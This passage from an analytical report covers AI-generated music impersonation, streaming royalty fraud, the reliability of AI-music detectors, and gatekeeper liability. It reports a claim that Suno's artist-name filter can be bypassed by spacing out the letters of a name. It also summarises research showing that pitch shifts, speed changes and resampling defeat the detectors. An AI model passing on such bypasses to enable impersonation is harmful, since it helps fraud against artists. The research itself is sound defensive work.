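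On March 25, the day *Rolling Stone* published an article about Campbell, a user under the name "Murphy Rider" sent videos to YouTube through the distributor Vydia. The videos never became public, because the user needed them only as reference copies for Content ID, YouTube's system for recognising copyrighted recordings. The user then used them to claim ownership of several of Campbell's videos. YouTube told her that she was now sharing the revenue from "Darling Corey" with the music's owners. The songs she plays are old enough to be in the public domain, but she owns her recordings of them.

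Vydia's founder, Roy LaManna, said the company had released the claims and banned the user. He also said that only 0.02% of its more than 6 million Content ID claims were invalid, which is still about 1,200 claims and includes only those that somebody found to be wrong. LaManna insisted that AI was not involved, because Content ID needs an exact match and an AI cover would not produce one. He suspects the user noticed that Campbell's recordings were missing from the fingerprint databases that distributors consult, and registered them first. If so, the matching software worked as designed and credited the user for registering first.

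OECD's *AI-Generated Music Impersonations and Copyright Fraud Target Folk Artist Murphy Campbell* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, attributes the copyright fraud to the AI songs. LaManna says the incidents were separate. He has an interest in saying so, because it would mean Vydia had no part in the impersonation, but his technical point about exact matches supports the claim. Campbell partly blames Vydia and thinks the problem goes deeper than one company.

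In August 2026 the singer Jason Isbell and three other musicians filed a proposed class action against the song generator Suno. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno*, the complaint is about the commercial use of the musicians' identities and makes no copyright claim. It alleges that typing "jason isbell" into Suno produced a song called "Paper Bell" with an imitation of his voice. Suno has said that its filters block artists' names. The plaintiffs say this is false, and that even where the filter works, users can get around it by putting spaces between the letters of a name.

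An effective filter would make it harder to produce a convincing imitation of Campbell or Isbell. It would have done little to stop "Riding High", which didn't sound like Lathe of Heaven. That sort of fake misleads listeners because it appears on the artist's page, so the song can sound like almost anything.

### Pages nobody is watching

Living artists and their fans at least notice fakes. Impostors were already using inactive artists' pages in 2024, when someone added two AI albums to the profile of Joy Wants Eternity, a band whose members had not written together in nearly ten years. KEXP's *AI-Generated Music Is Siphoning Streams from Artists in Seattle and Beyond* (2024) reports that a band member's friend had to warn people on Instagram. The member was mostly embarrassed that listeners might think the band had become much worse.

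In 2025, a song called "Water Spring Mountain" appeared under the name of Here We Go Magic, a band that had released nothing since 2015. Its singer, Luke Temple, told NPR that targeting dormant bands makes sense, "because who's to say we're even checking". Michigan Public's *Your favorite band has a new single?* (2025), which carries the NPR report, says Spotify promised to remove the song soon after a journalist asked about it, but most victims don't have a journalist to ask for them.

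Dead artists depend on whoever looks after their catalogue to object to fakes. In July 2025, the Spotify page of Blaze Foley, a Texas country singer who died in 1989, had a new song called "Together", which Spotify later removed (Ross, 2025, *AI-generated tracks are showing up on deceased musician’s Spotify pages*). Craig McDonald, who owns the label that releases Foley's music, could object on his behalf. In August 2026, the profile of Sonny Criss, a saxophonist who died in 1977, had two new singles with anime girls on the covers (Wilkins, 2026, *Spotify and YouTube Profiles of Legendary Jazz Musicians Hijacked*). YouTube had replaced Criss's picture with one of the girls. The singles listed the publisher "Ami bacuk", as did fakes under the names of the cornetist Red Nichols and the clarinettist Jimmie Noone.

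Those singles were jazz tunes with a saxophone. Wilkins thought that without the covers they would be hard to tell from Criss's own work, and music identification software could not match them to any existing recording. A living musician can disown a fake in a public statement, but when the musician is dead and has a long, muddled discography, a newcomer may take the fake for a lost recording.

### Taking a fake down

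Portman and Bender asked each service separately to remove the fakes, and the responses took between 24 hours and eight weeks. The jazz pianist Benny Green found himself credited on an album he had not made. His manager tried to get it removed and Green asked his fans for help, but it was still streaming on Spotify a week later. The distributor that sent the music to every service could presumably also recall it from all of them, but a victim often doesn't know which distributor to contact.

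*The Great AI Surf Scam*, by Storm Surge of Reverb, describes a radio DJ's attempt to trace fake albums that appeared under the names of surf-rock bands. The DJ had noticed that the station's playlist software sometimes filled in a label name made up of "DK" and a string of numbers, which the DJ believed meant DistroKid. Hoping to find similar clues to the fakes, the DJ learned about ISRCs, the codes that identify individual recordings, but never found out who was responsible.

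Removing the track also leaves the uploader free to try again. A second fake album appeared under Portman's name within days of the first, though nobody has shown that the same person uploaded both. Unless the distributor closes the account and recognises its owner next time, the impostor loses only a song that cost almost nothing to make.

### What Spotify now offers

Spotify has introduced more controls than any other service in these cases. They differ most in what happens if the artist does nothing.

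| Control | Who gets it | If the artist does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a release on the wrong page | Artists who notice the release | The fake stays up, unless Spotify or someone else catches it |
| "Verified by Spotify" badge | Artists who pass Spotify's review | New releases still reach the page |
| Artist Profile Protection, standard setting | A limited test group that switches it on | The release goes live under the artist's name |
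| Artist Profile Protection, approval setting | A smaller group of frequent targets | The release does not carry the artist's name |

The first improvements came in September 2025, when Spotify's *Fighting Impersonation, Spam, and Deception* set out the rule against unauthorised voice clones, which gives artists clear grounds for a complaint. It also covered music sent to the wrong artist's profile, whether or not AI had made it, and announced trials with distributors to stop this at the source. Artists could report a mismatched release before it came out if they knew it was coming. A year later, Maiberg's song still got through. One test can't show how many other fakes the new measures stopped, but it shows that an impostor needed no special skill to get past them.

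The badge, introduced in April 2026, normally requires 1,000 followers and at least 10,000 monthly listeners for three consecutive months. Spotify makes exceptions for artists who have mattered to music history or are gaining momentum. It also looks for signs of a real person, such as concert dates, merchandise and linked social media accounts, and excludes profiles that mainly represent AI performers. Joy Wants Eternity would struggle to qualify, and Sonny Criss has no concert dates. The badge helps listeners tell human acts from invented ones, but it doesn't help them spot a fake song on a human act's page, and may even make the song more convincing.

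The same limit applies to Spotify's "AI Personas" label, which Carman (2026) reported in August in *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they're humans or AI*. The label marks AI-created profiles, but Lathe of Heaven's profile belongs to a human band.

Artist Profile Protection, which Spotify announced in March 2026, comes closest to the confirmation Bender wanted. At launch, CD Baby warned its customers that anyone who opted in would have to review every release, and that forgetting could delay or block their own music. Spotify has since loosened the rules. According to its current help page, artists get a notice when a release arrives under their name, and can remove their name before the release or up to 28 days after it. If they ignore the notice, the release goes ahead.

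This default spares forgetful artists from blocking their own albums, but it leaves unmonitored profiles open to fakes. The approval setting reverses it, holding releases until the artist approves them. Spotify gives artists who use the setting a code, called an artist key, to share with distributors they trust, and a release that arrives with the key goes live without further approval. An impostor who knows only the artist's name could not publish to the profile without approval, which makes this by far the strongest of the four controls. But it is available to the fewest artists, and someone has to switch it on. An estate or old label could do that for a dead musician if it has access to the profile. Spotify acknowledges that profiles nobody actively manages are especially vulnerable.

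During the trial, Spotify's tool lets artists block releases from only some distributors. Declining a release takes the artist's name off it, but the artist may still have to report the music separately. The tool also works only on Spotify, while Maiberg's song reached three other services.

An impostor can also avoid using the artist's exact name. King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard, an Australian rock band, took its music off Spotify in protest and then found an AI clone there, according to Relix's *King Gizzard & The Lizard Wizard Respond to AI Clone on Spotify*. A reader of The Honest Broker recalled that the clone called itself "King Lizard Wizard" and copied the band's songs, including the lyrics. Benedict Cork, a British singer, posted part of an unfinished song on TikTok in February 2026. Within days, a complete version with an AI-written second verse was on streaming services under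 the name Eduardo Arguelles, so a notice triggered by Cork's name would not have reached him. He had the song removed after a few days.

### Books and podcasts

Self-published books have much the same weakness. Amazon's Kindle Direct Publishing lets self-publishers type in the author's name, and a duplicate is not suspicious in itself because real authors share names. In August 2023 Jane Friedman, an American writer on the publishing business, found about half a dozen books on Amazon under her name that she had not written and that she believed were AI-generated. Goodreads, the book review site Amazon owns, had listed them on her profile. Amazon first asked her for a trademark registration of her name. Like most authors, she had none, and Amazon removed the books only after her complaint attracted attention online.

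Amazon is both the distributor and the shop, so Friedman knew whom to complain to, while Portman had to deal with several services and an unknown distributor. A single sale of a fake book can also earn more than a thousand plays of a fake song do. Fraudsters can also write about an author instead of posing as one. In early 2024 the technology journalist Kara Swisher found apparently AI-written biographies of herself on Amazon around the time her memoir came out. Anyone may publish an unauthorised biography, so a check on the author's name would have found nothing wrong.

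Podcasters have a better defence against misattributed releases. A show normally reaches Apple Podcasts or Spotify through a feed that its owner controls with a login, so nobody can add an episode just by typing the host's name into a form. Impostors copy the host instead. MIT FutureTech's *The MIT AI Risk Initiative featured in Rolling Stone* (2026) points to reports of podcasters and other online creators finding AI replicas of themselves promoting companies they had never heard of. The advertiser pays for such a fake, which can circulate elsewhere while the host's own feed stays secure. An incident database at MIT had 211 records of AI-assisted disinformation and scams in 2025, up from 20 in 2022. The database covers far more than podcasts and relies on press reports, so some of the increase may be due to more coverage.

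## How much of this fraud is there, and how well can it be detected?

Nobody knows how much royalty fraud there is, because a successful scheme looks like ordinary music with ordinary listeners. The three main kinds of published figures all count fraud that streaming services caught, so they depend on the detection tools used.

Audio fingerprinting reduces a recording to a compact summary of its sound and looks for the same summary in a database of known recordings. An AI-music detector looks for traces that song generators leave in the audio. Listening-pattern analysis examines plays rather than sound, for example how many hours a day an account streams, or whether the same few thousand accounts are the only audience for hundreds of unknown artists.

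The three give very different results on the frauds described so far.

| | Smith's AI songs, played by bots | "Riding High" on Lathe of Heaven's page | A sped-up copy of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio fingerprinting | No match, because the songs are new | No match | A match, unless the change of speed defeats the software |
| AI-music detector | A flag, if it covers the generator | A flag, if it covers the generator | Nothing, because humans made the recording |
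| Listening patterns | Suspicious, if someone adds up plays across artists | Nothing, if the listeners are real fans | Nothing, if the listeners are real |

Even a correct detection result doesn't prove fraud. A fingerprint match shows that two recordings are the same, but not who owns them, which is how a stranger could claim Murphy Campbell's videos. An AI flag shows that someone used AI to make a song, which most services allow. Bot plays show that somebody ran bots, but the musician may have hired a promoter without knowing that the promoter used them. To show impersonation, someone still has to ask the artist.

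### What a song generator leaves behind

Most song generators work on a compressed version of the music, then use a decoder to expand it into full-quality audio in several steps. Each step typically inserts zeros between the existing values and smooths over the gaps with a small filter. *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), by Deezer's research team, explains that inserting zeros copies the sound's frequency spectrum several times, and each copy includes a spike from the bottom of the spectrum. The filter is too simple to remove all of these spikes, so the finished audio has small, evenly spaced spikes that no instrument produced.

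The number of spikes follows from the decoder's design. If the steps multiply the number of values by k in total, the result has k/2 + 1 spikes, rounding k/2 down. Encodec, a widely used decoder, expands the audio by factors of 8, 5, 4 and 2:

8 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 320

320 ÷ 2 + 1 = 161 spikes

The music a decoder is trained on doesn't affect where the spikes fall. The Deezer team trained another decoder four times on three different music collections, and the spikes landed in the same places each time. The team's detector averages the spectrum over the whole track, which blurs the melody and makes the spikes stand out. A simple statistical model then classifies the track by whether the pattern resembles a generator's.

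The team tested the detector on commercial generators using AI songs from *SONICS* (Rahman, Paul and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 49,074 Suno and Udio songs and 48,090 human ones. The detector correctly classified 99.97% of human tracks, which came from a different archive, and caught every song from the two generator versions in its training data. It also caught nearly every song from two older versions of Suno that were not in that data, but only 39.83% of songs from an unfamiliar version of Udio. The team suspects that Udio had changed its decoder between versions.

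Rahman and colleagues built a larger detector that can also pick up long-range patterns such as repeated verses. It had not been trained on that same Udio version either, and it caught 26% of the version's output when given five seconds of a song and 96% when given two minutes. The longer excerpt takes more computing, which matters to a service that receives over 150,000 tracks a day.

People are worse than software at detecting AI music. Rahman and colleagues played 25-second clips to three listeners, who caught 66% of the AI songs and correctly accepted 78% of the human ones. Three listeners are too few to be conclusive, but people did even worse in a much larger survey. Deezer and the polling company Ipsos played two AI songs and one human song to 9,000 people in eight countries, and 97% could not tell them apart. If the test was to classify all three songs correctly, listeners did worse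 than chance, since random guessing would succeed one time in eight. Either way, a streaming service can't rely on its staff or customers to find AI music by ear.

### Altered audio and unfamiliar music

Detection scores near 100% come from tests on clean files from familiar generators. Deezer researchers Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) warned about this in their first detector paper, *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*. They passed each of 25,000 human recordings through nine decoder settings, so that the real and artificial versions differed only in the decoder's traces. Their detector reached 99.8% accuracy. When they shifted the pitch of the tracks by up to two semitones, which anyone can do with ordinary audio software, detection of the Encodec versions fell from about 100% to about 1%. Saving the files again in a low-quality format cut overall accuracy to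 between 58% and 74%, where guessing would give 50%.

The detector still classified more than 99% of the human tracks correctly after all these changes. It seems to have learned to call a track human whenever it finds no trace of a generator, so it misses AI music rather than flagging human work. Afchar and colleagues restored its accuracy by retraining it on altered audio, but they expected the problem to return, because "there will always be an unseen manipulation or generation method". They compared the upkeep to updating antivirus software.

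Speed changes are the most awkward case, because so many honest people make them. Fans post sped-up songs on TikTok, and whole genres rely on them. A faster playback also moves every spike to a higher frequency, where the detector isn't looking. Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, who include two Deezer researchers, found a neat way round this. Playing a track α times faster multiplies each frequency f by α, and on a logarithmic scale multiplication becomes addition:

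log(α × f) = log α + log f

On that scale, a speed change shifts the whole pattern of spikes sideways without changing its shape, so the detector can slide its template along until it fits. The position where it fits also shows how much the uploader changed the speed.

They tested this on Suno version 5 songs at 0.7 to 1.4 times normal speed. They scored detectors by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of AI songs a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The older Deezer method scored 0.998 on clean songs and 0.008 on altered ones. The new one, after training on altered songs, scored 0.986. It scored only 0.279 on pitch-shifted songs, and the team did not test it on equalisation or file compression. It needs retraining for each new generator, though that takes less than five minutes.

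Someone can evade detection without understanding any of this. According to Dugelay and colleagues, *The AI Music Arms Race* (2025), a study of 30,000 full tracks, found that even resampling, a routine file conversion, could reverse a detector's classification of many AI songs. This happened with a commercial detector as well as academic ones.

Liu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) made the widest comparison so far in *MUSEBENCH*. They assembled 361,166 tracks, including the output of ten generators, and tested 11 detectors. Five detectors were at least 99.5% accurate on clean material. They also tested the detectors on 8,672 human recordings from before 2010, taken from an archive that the detectors had not trained on. The best of those five accepted 79.8% of these recordings as human, and the other four accepted fewer than 60%. Deezer's published method was less accurate on the clean material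 but did best on the older recordings, accepting 94.4% as human.

These five detectors presumably learned to treat some feature particular to the human recordings in their training data, such as their source or compression, as a sign of human music. Afchar and colleagues had warned of this problem. If all the human examples are classical and all the AI examples are rap, a detector can score perfectly by recognising rap. The Deezer method avoids the problem by checking only for decoder traces, but this makes it easier to evade. In the same tests, it missed 93.6% of AI tracks after changes of pitch or timing, and 36.8% of tracks in which an AI had reworked a human recording.

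The two commercial products in the comparison did worse than the best academic detectors. Ircam Amplify missed 28.9% of AI tracks, and 63.6% after Liu and colleagues converted them to MP3. Resemble AI, better known for detecting fake speech, wrongly flagged 70.8% of the human music as AI-generated.

Deezer's system may well do better than any of these figures. Oh (2026) tested the published version of the method in *ArtifactBench* and notes that Deezer runs a different detector. That detector can already handle several generators, and the company says it has made progress on detecting AI music without examples from the generator that made it. Nobody outside the company has published a test of Deezer's detector on the scale of Liu's.

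Other kinds of evidence may be harder to disguise. *AI-Generated Song Detection via Lyrics Transcripts* (2025) tests a detector that transcribes a song's lyrics and uses only the words to classify them as written by AI or by a person. When songs were pitch-shifted, its best version still caught about 90% of the AI songs, compared with 59% for a detector that analyses the sound. When trained only on Suno songs, it caught 86% of Udio songs, compared with 57% for the sound-based detector. But it doesn't work on instrumentals, and it would presumably miss AI recordings of human-written lyrics.

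Edited human music is another gap in detection. A fan's slowed-down remix isn't AI-generated, but editing software has changed its spectrum. *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task* (2026) therefore tests edited recordings separately, using variants of related songs from online uploads. A service that skips this test could label remixes as AI.

Fake-play detection has had much less public scrutiny than AI-song detection. Researchers can download AI songs and test a detector on them, but only the streaming services have the listening records, so outsiders cannot check whether a stream that Deezer calls fraudulent really is.

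### What Deezer counts

Deezer publishes the longest series of figures on AI uploads. It received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025 and 30,000 in September. In November, Deezer (2025) reported 50,000 a day, or 34% of all uploads. Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply* reports that this had risen to 60,000 a day, or 39%, by January 2026. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) gives almost 75,000 a day in April.

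Dividing the AI tracks by their share gives the total number of uploads, and subtracting the AI tracks leaves everything else.

| Date | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | All other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | about 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | about 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | about 95,000 |

The last column hardly changes. Daily uploads to Deezer grew by about 23,000 between November and April, and AI music accounts for all of that growth. These figures show no sign that musicians stopped releasing songs or switched to AI in large numbers, although Deezer's rounding could hide a small change.

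Deezer's daily count of AI-generated tracks has since levelled off. It was about 90,000 in June and still "nearly 90,000" in October, according to Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, a Deezer newsroom announcement. Uploads of AI music may have stopped growing, or uploaders may have become better at hiding it. The count alone doesn't show which, because tracks that get past the detector are counted under "all other tracks".

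The totals are hard to reconcile with the daily figures. Deezer tagged 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025, and Wendel puts the total from January 2025 to August 2026 at more than 42 million. The difference is almost 29 million tracks in the first eight months of 2026, or nearly 118,000 a day, but Deezer was receiving at most 90,000 a day. Deezer may have rechecked its older catalogue with a better detector, or the 2025 total may leave out tracks found before Deezer began labelling them that June. The daily figures are probably more reliable.

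Deezer's upload count also includes music that isn't fraudulent, such as a birthday song that a hobbyist makes for a friend and puts on every service. It covers only fully AI-generated music, so it might miss a human song with a cloned voice. Deezer also now licenses its detector to other organisations, including the French collecting society Sacem, which gives it a commercial reason to publicise the problem. However, one other service, Tidal, reports a similar figure, with AI music making up more than 43% of its uploads over three months in late 2026. Distributors send most releases to every service at once, so the two services should have similar figures if Deezer's are about right.

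### How much of the listening is fake

Deezer's fraud rate of up to 85% on AI tracks, against 8% across its catalogue, can make it seem that AI is behind most streaming fraud. But AI tracks draw only 1–3% of its streams:

1% × 85% = 0.85% of all streams

3% × 85% = 2.55% of all streams

So fake plays of AI tracks make up between 0.85% and 2.55% of all streams on Deezer. Since 8% of all streams are fake, AI tracks account for between about a tenth and a third of the fake plays. The rest, at least two-thirds, go to music that Deezer does not classify as AI-generated. Some of it may be AI music that the detector missed, but unless it missed a great deal, most fake plays go to music that people made, as in the Danish case.

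By the same figures, genuine listening to AI tracks makes up 0.15% of Deezer's streams, or 0.45% at the top of the range. Deezer does not recommend these tracks, and they seem to spread further on other services. Deezer looked at more than 53,000 people who joined it in October 2026, mostly from competitors, and nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists (Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). In the survey published with that figure, 74% of streaming users thought they had none.

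Other estimates of fake streams are lower than 8%. France's Centre national de la musique, a public body, used data from streaming services to estimate the share in France at between 1% and 3% in 2021. Fraud may have grown since then, because song generators were not yet widely available. The study could also count only the fake streams that the services had detected, and each service used its own criteria. A higher percentage can therefore mean more fraud or better detection.

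Spotify's best-known figure is the 75 million "spammy tracks" it says it has removed. That category depends on the uploader's conduct, not on whether AI made the music, and the figure can't be converted into a number of fake streams or a sum of money. Deezer often cites a forecast that nearly 25% of creators' revenue, or as much as €4 billion, could be at risk by 2028. The forecast comes from a study by CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy. It can't be converted into an estimate of fraud either, because it covers AI's threat to musicians' incomes in general, including legal competition.

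A sound comparison would require every service to publish how many streams it checked, how many it rejected and why, and how many rejections it later reversed. Deezer publishes more than its rivals, but its figures do not include reversals.

### What a 1% error does to honest musicians

At Deezer's scale, even a small error rate affects many people. In April 2026, Deezer counted about 95,000 tracks a day that were not AI-made. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of them would make about 950 errors a day, or nearly 350,000 a year.

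If a detector catches 99% of AI tracks and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, the share of its flags that are mistakes depends on how many uploads are AI-made. When 75,000 AI tracks make up nearly half of all uploads, the detector would catch 74,250 of them, and only about 1.3% of all its flags would be mistakes. If a small distributor gets 1,000 songs, of which 50 are AI-made, the same detector would catch about 49 or 50 of those and wrongly flag 9 or 10 human songs, so about one flag in six would be a mistake.

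The real error rate depends on the music. Applying the error rates from tests of Deezer's published method to 95,000 tracks a day gives a wide range of daily errors.

| Source of the human music in the test | Wrongly flagged | Equivalent at 95,000 tracks a day |
|---|---|---|
| Deezer team's own test | 0.03% | about 30 |
| Oh, open music archive | 2% | about 1,900 |
| Liu and colleagues, recordings from before 2010 | 5.6% | about 5,300 |
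| Oh, difficult examples from the web | 21% | about 20,000 |

The last row is based on only a handful of wrongly flagged songs. Oh had gathered them as hard cases, and new releases are unlikely to be that difficult on average. Even without that row, the figures for one method differ by a factor of almost 200.

Believe, the French company that owns the distributor TuneCore, calls its detector, AI Radar, "99% reliable". This could mean at least three things. If the detector is wrong about 1% of human tracks, it would flag 950 of them a day at Deezer's volume. If 99% of its flags are correct, about 750 of every 75,000 flags would be mistakes. If it catches 99% of AI tracks, it could still flag many human tracks, since a detector that called everything AI would catch 100%. In each case, the percentage is of little use unless readers know what kind of music Believe tested and whether anyone had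 altered it. Detectors that scored above 99% in Liu's comparison later flagged more than 40% of unfamiliar human recordings.

Small errors also add up within a single music library, which is a reason for caution about Deezer's 57%. If a detector wrongly flags a fraction p of human tracks, the chance that a library of 500 human tracks contains at least one false flag is

1 − (1 − p)^500

If the detector wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 songs, these errors alone would make about 5% of listeners appear to own AI music. At 1 in 1,000 the share is 39%, and at 1 in 100 it is almost everyone. The true effect is probably smaller, because people's playlists overlap and a famous song wrongly labeled as AI would quickly draw complaints. But the 57% figure is convincing only if Deezer's detector makes far fewer mistakes than most of those in the public tests.

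Listening to three minutes of each of the 75,000 tracks flagged daily would take 3,750 hours, or about 470 people working eight-hour shifts, and the listening tests suggest that many of them would guess wrong. Dugelay and colleagues still want a person involved. They argue that a false accusation can do a musician irreparable financial and reputational harm, so a detector's score should be one signal among several and never the only reason for a penalty.

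Requiring two kinds of evidence makes false flags much rarer. If a detector and a fake-play check each wrongly flag 1% of honest tracks, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will flag only 1 in 10,000, or fewer than ten tracks a day. In practice the mistakes may overlap. Simple electronic music for sleeping might trip the detector, and listeners who leave it playing all night might trip the fake-play check.

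The harm from a false flag depends on what the service does with flagged tracks. Deezer labels them and drops them from recommendations, but withholds royalties only on plays it considers fake. In July 2026, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*, it also decided to delete AI tracks with fake plays and those that nobody had played for six months. A human musician whose track is wrongly flagged as AI and goes unplayed for six months could therefore lose it, quite possibly without noticing.

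### Labels that depend on who is asked

Streaming services also differ in how they tell listeners about AI music. Deezer and the French service Qobuz run their own detectors and label what they find. Apple Music's Transparency Tags, introduced in March 2026, rely on record labels and distributors to declare the use of AI. Spotify labels AI personas and is testing AI credits in song information, which the music's owners supply. People committing fraud have a strong incentive not to declare that they used AI.

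In December 2026 *The Guardian* reported on a leaked study by one of the three major record companies, which it did not name. The study found AI-generated songs with millions of plays and no AI label on Deezer, Tidal, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube. *Music streaming platforms failed to label AI-generated songs, leaked report shows* (Lee, 2026) names two well-known AI acts whose songs were among them, Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue. The same release could be labelled on one service but not on another.

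A major record company competes with AI acts for the same royalties, so it has an interest in this finding. The published examples are also prominent acts, which gives no idea of what proportion of AI tracks lack labels. But the services did not dispute the examples. Their replies, as summarised by Houghton (2026), in *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers*, show why each label was missing:

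| Service | Response |
|---|---|
| Apple Music | Is asking the labels and distributors concerned to check the tracks and add tags |
| Spotify | Labels AI personas only where listeners might mistake them for humans |
| YouTube | Updated the tracks that the newspaper had pointed out |
| Deezer | Says that uploaders can strip out AI traces with special tools, and expects a future update to catch these tracks |
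| Tidal | Did not reply |

Apple refers the question back to the companies that left the tag off. Spotify's rule seems to cover acts that pose as human musicians, but those in the newspaper's examples still had no label when the article came out. Spotify also says it does not promote AI-generated music in its playlists or algorithms, but it can apply that policy only to tracks it knows are AI-generated.

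Deezer's explanation fits the laboratory evidence, in which changing the pitch was enough to hide most AI tracks from Deezer's published detection method. Deezer misses some tracks even though the leaked study rated it the most consistent labeller of the five services. Ed Newton-Rex, a copyright campaigner and former technology executive, told *The Guardian* that the platforms were "very permissive" and relied too heavily on uploaders' honesty. Detection would reduce that reliance but introduce the errors described above.

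Listeners want labels that current detectors can't reliably provide. In the 2026 Deezer-Ipsos survey, 80% of respondents wanted labels on both fully AI-generated music and music made with some help from AI. Most detectors are trained on fully AI-generated songs and classify a track only as AI or not, and several of those that Liu and colleagues tested missed a third or more of the partly AI tracks. In the survey, 45% considered it acceptable for a favourite artist to use AI only to master a recording, but a musician who did so might get the same label as someone who generated a song from a prompt, or no label at all.

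Deezer plans to let users hide AI music from their search results by the end of 2026. Tidal will remove and ban AI music from mid-December. Tracks that uploaders have disguised are the most likely to escape the ban, and a human musician whose release is wrongly flagged could lose it.

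## Which intermediaries are best placed to block the fraud?

A detector can flag a song, but a company still has to refuse it, close the account or hold back the money. Legal scholars have long argued over when the law should require this of someone who did nothing wrong. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) considered this question for people who neither commit the misconduct nor gain most from it but might be able to prevent it, such as a crooked company's accountant.

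Kraakman set four conditions for making a gatekeeper liable: penalties aimed at the wrongdoers have failed to deter them; the gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to step in; it can stop the conduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they could go; and legal rules can get it to do so at a reasonable cost.

Streaming fraud plainly meets the condition about penalties, since courts have convicted so few people. It mostly meets the condition about incentives, because bots take money from other musicians, not from the distributor or the streaming service. The companies that handle the royalty vary a great deal in whether they can stop fraudsters who have alternatives, and in what that would cost.

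Ronald Mann and Seth Belzley applied similar reasoning to the internet in *The Promise of Internet Intermediary Liability* (2005). They thought courts focused too much on an intermediary's fault and should look for whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. The intermediary most at fault may not be the one best placed to stop the fraud. The AI company that sold Michael Smith his songs for a share of the revenue seems more to blame than any bank that handled his money, but he could have replaced it with another song generator.

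Other scholars worry about what happens when the approach works. Natasha Tusikov's book *Chokepoints* (2016) describes how payment firms, search engines and online marketplaces came to police counterfeit goods worldwide under informal agreements that governments pressed on them, with little protection for people wrongly accused. In *The New Gatekeepers* (2020), Van Loo sees such policing as a useful tool for regulators short of money, but warns that a badly designed version creates "unaccountable authority".

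These works suggest judging an intermediary by how few rivals it has, how much of the fraud it can see, what losses or other harm its refusals cause (including mistaken ones), how easily a fraudster can go elsewhere, and whether the company itself loses when the fraud succeeds.

### What happened when banks cut off spammers

The best evidence on chokepoints comes from spam email. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) followed the trade from the message to the delivered parcel. They collected nearly a billion spam links between August and October 2010, visited the sites, and picked out those selling medicines, replica luxury goods and pirated software. Most belonged to affiliate programs, which run the shops and pay spammers a commission on sales. The team then placed more than 100 orders to see which banks received the payments.

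A spam shop needs a web address, a server and a bank that will accept card payments. The bank was much the hardest to replace. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods, measured by the volume of spam advertising them. The researchers could not find a provider willing to open a new account in less than five days, and a seller who lost an account could also lose the revenue that the bank was holding back against refunds. One Russian company, NauNet, had registered almost 40% of the addresses, but a new address could cost less than a dollar, and a server that ignored complaints cost as little as $30 a month.

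The team could not order from every site, so it calculated the 95% figure by assuming that all of a program's shops used the same bank. Its test orders supported this assumption, with two small exceptions.

In 2011 nobody knew whether banks would act. Visa then tightened its rules, and brand owners began making test purchases and sending the evidence to the card networks, which traced the seller's bank and threatened it with fines. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues measured the result in *Priceless* (2012). They tracked 40 programs for over two years, placed 429 successful orders and had the details of about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the seller's account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

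The table shows what a seller did next after an account went out of use.

| Type of seller | Kept using the same bank | Moved to another bank | No further successful orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines, no complaint (141 accounts) | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| Medicines, after a complaint (32) | 9% | 78% | 13% |
| Pirated software, no complaint (44) | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Pirated software, after a complaint (16) | 13% | 50% | 38% |

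The numbers are small, but complaints drove medicine sellers to new banks without putting more of them out of business, while software sellers were twice as likely to stop. One big software company had targeted all of the affiliate programs selling pirated software at once, and then every new account they opened, so banks had nothing to gain from taking them on. A post on a Russian-language forum read "All OEM affiliate programs have closed," using the trade's name for pirated software. Two programs kept their banks by dropping that company's products, because only a brand's owner could complain about it.

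Sellers also tried to hide. About 10% of medicine sales carried a false business code in 2010, compared with close to 70% in the last two months of the study. One software seller charged cards through the account of a car rental agency in Spain. Some programs demanded identity documents to keep out test buyers, which also put off real buyers, and one affiliate complained that only about 10% of orders were going through. So even when sellers escaped a ban, doing so cost them money. *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* (Park, 2016) found that cutting off payments also hampered services that knock websites offline for a fee.

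In royalty fraud, someone like Smith collects money from a few streaming services through a distributor, whereas a pill seller collected it from thousands of customers. The distributor therefore plays the role that the bank played in the spam trade. But a distributor is easier to replace, since a spammer needed days or weeks to find another bank and a new plan with DistroKid or TuneCore starts at $24.99.

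Proof is also harder to get, because nobody outside a streaming service can show that a song's listeners are bots. By contrast, a software company could prove its case with a single test purchase, and a musician can prove impersonation almost as easily by pointing to the fake.

### How much goes through DistroKid

DistroKid says it delivers about 40% of all new music released worldwide (Boles). Court filings suggest its share is higher on at least one major streaming service, which received nearly 12 million tracks from DistroKid in six months, over half of the service's uploads. *UMG, Sony Sue DistroKid To Reveal Scale Of Suno, AI Music* (Houghton, 2026) reports this figure from a dispute in which Universal and Sony want DistroKid's records of AI music.

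Two other widely quoted figures are that 75.8% of 1,551 AI tracks came through DistroKid in early 2026 and that 90.4% were made with Suno. They come from the Sonic Intelligence Academy (SIQA), a company that runs charts of AI music, though Boles credits them to IFPI's Streaming Integrity Initiative. TuneCore had the next largest share among distributors, at 4.7% (Wieduwilt, *9 in 10 commercially released AI tracks in Q1 2026*). A second report, SIQA (2026), covers 1,743 tracks submitted between April and August. Houghton reports that 92.8% of those were made with Suno and 77.6% came through DistroKid.

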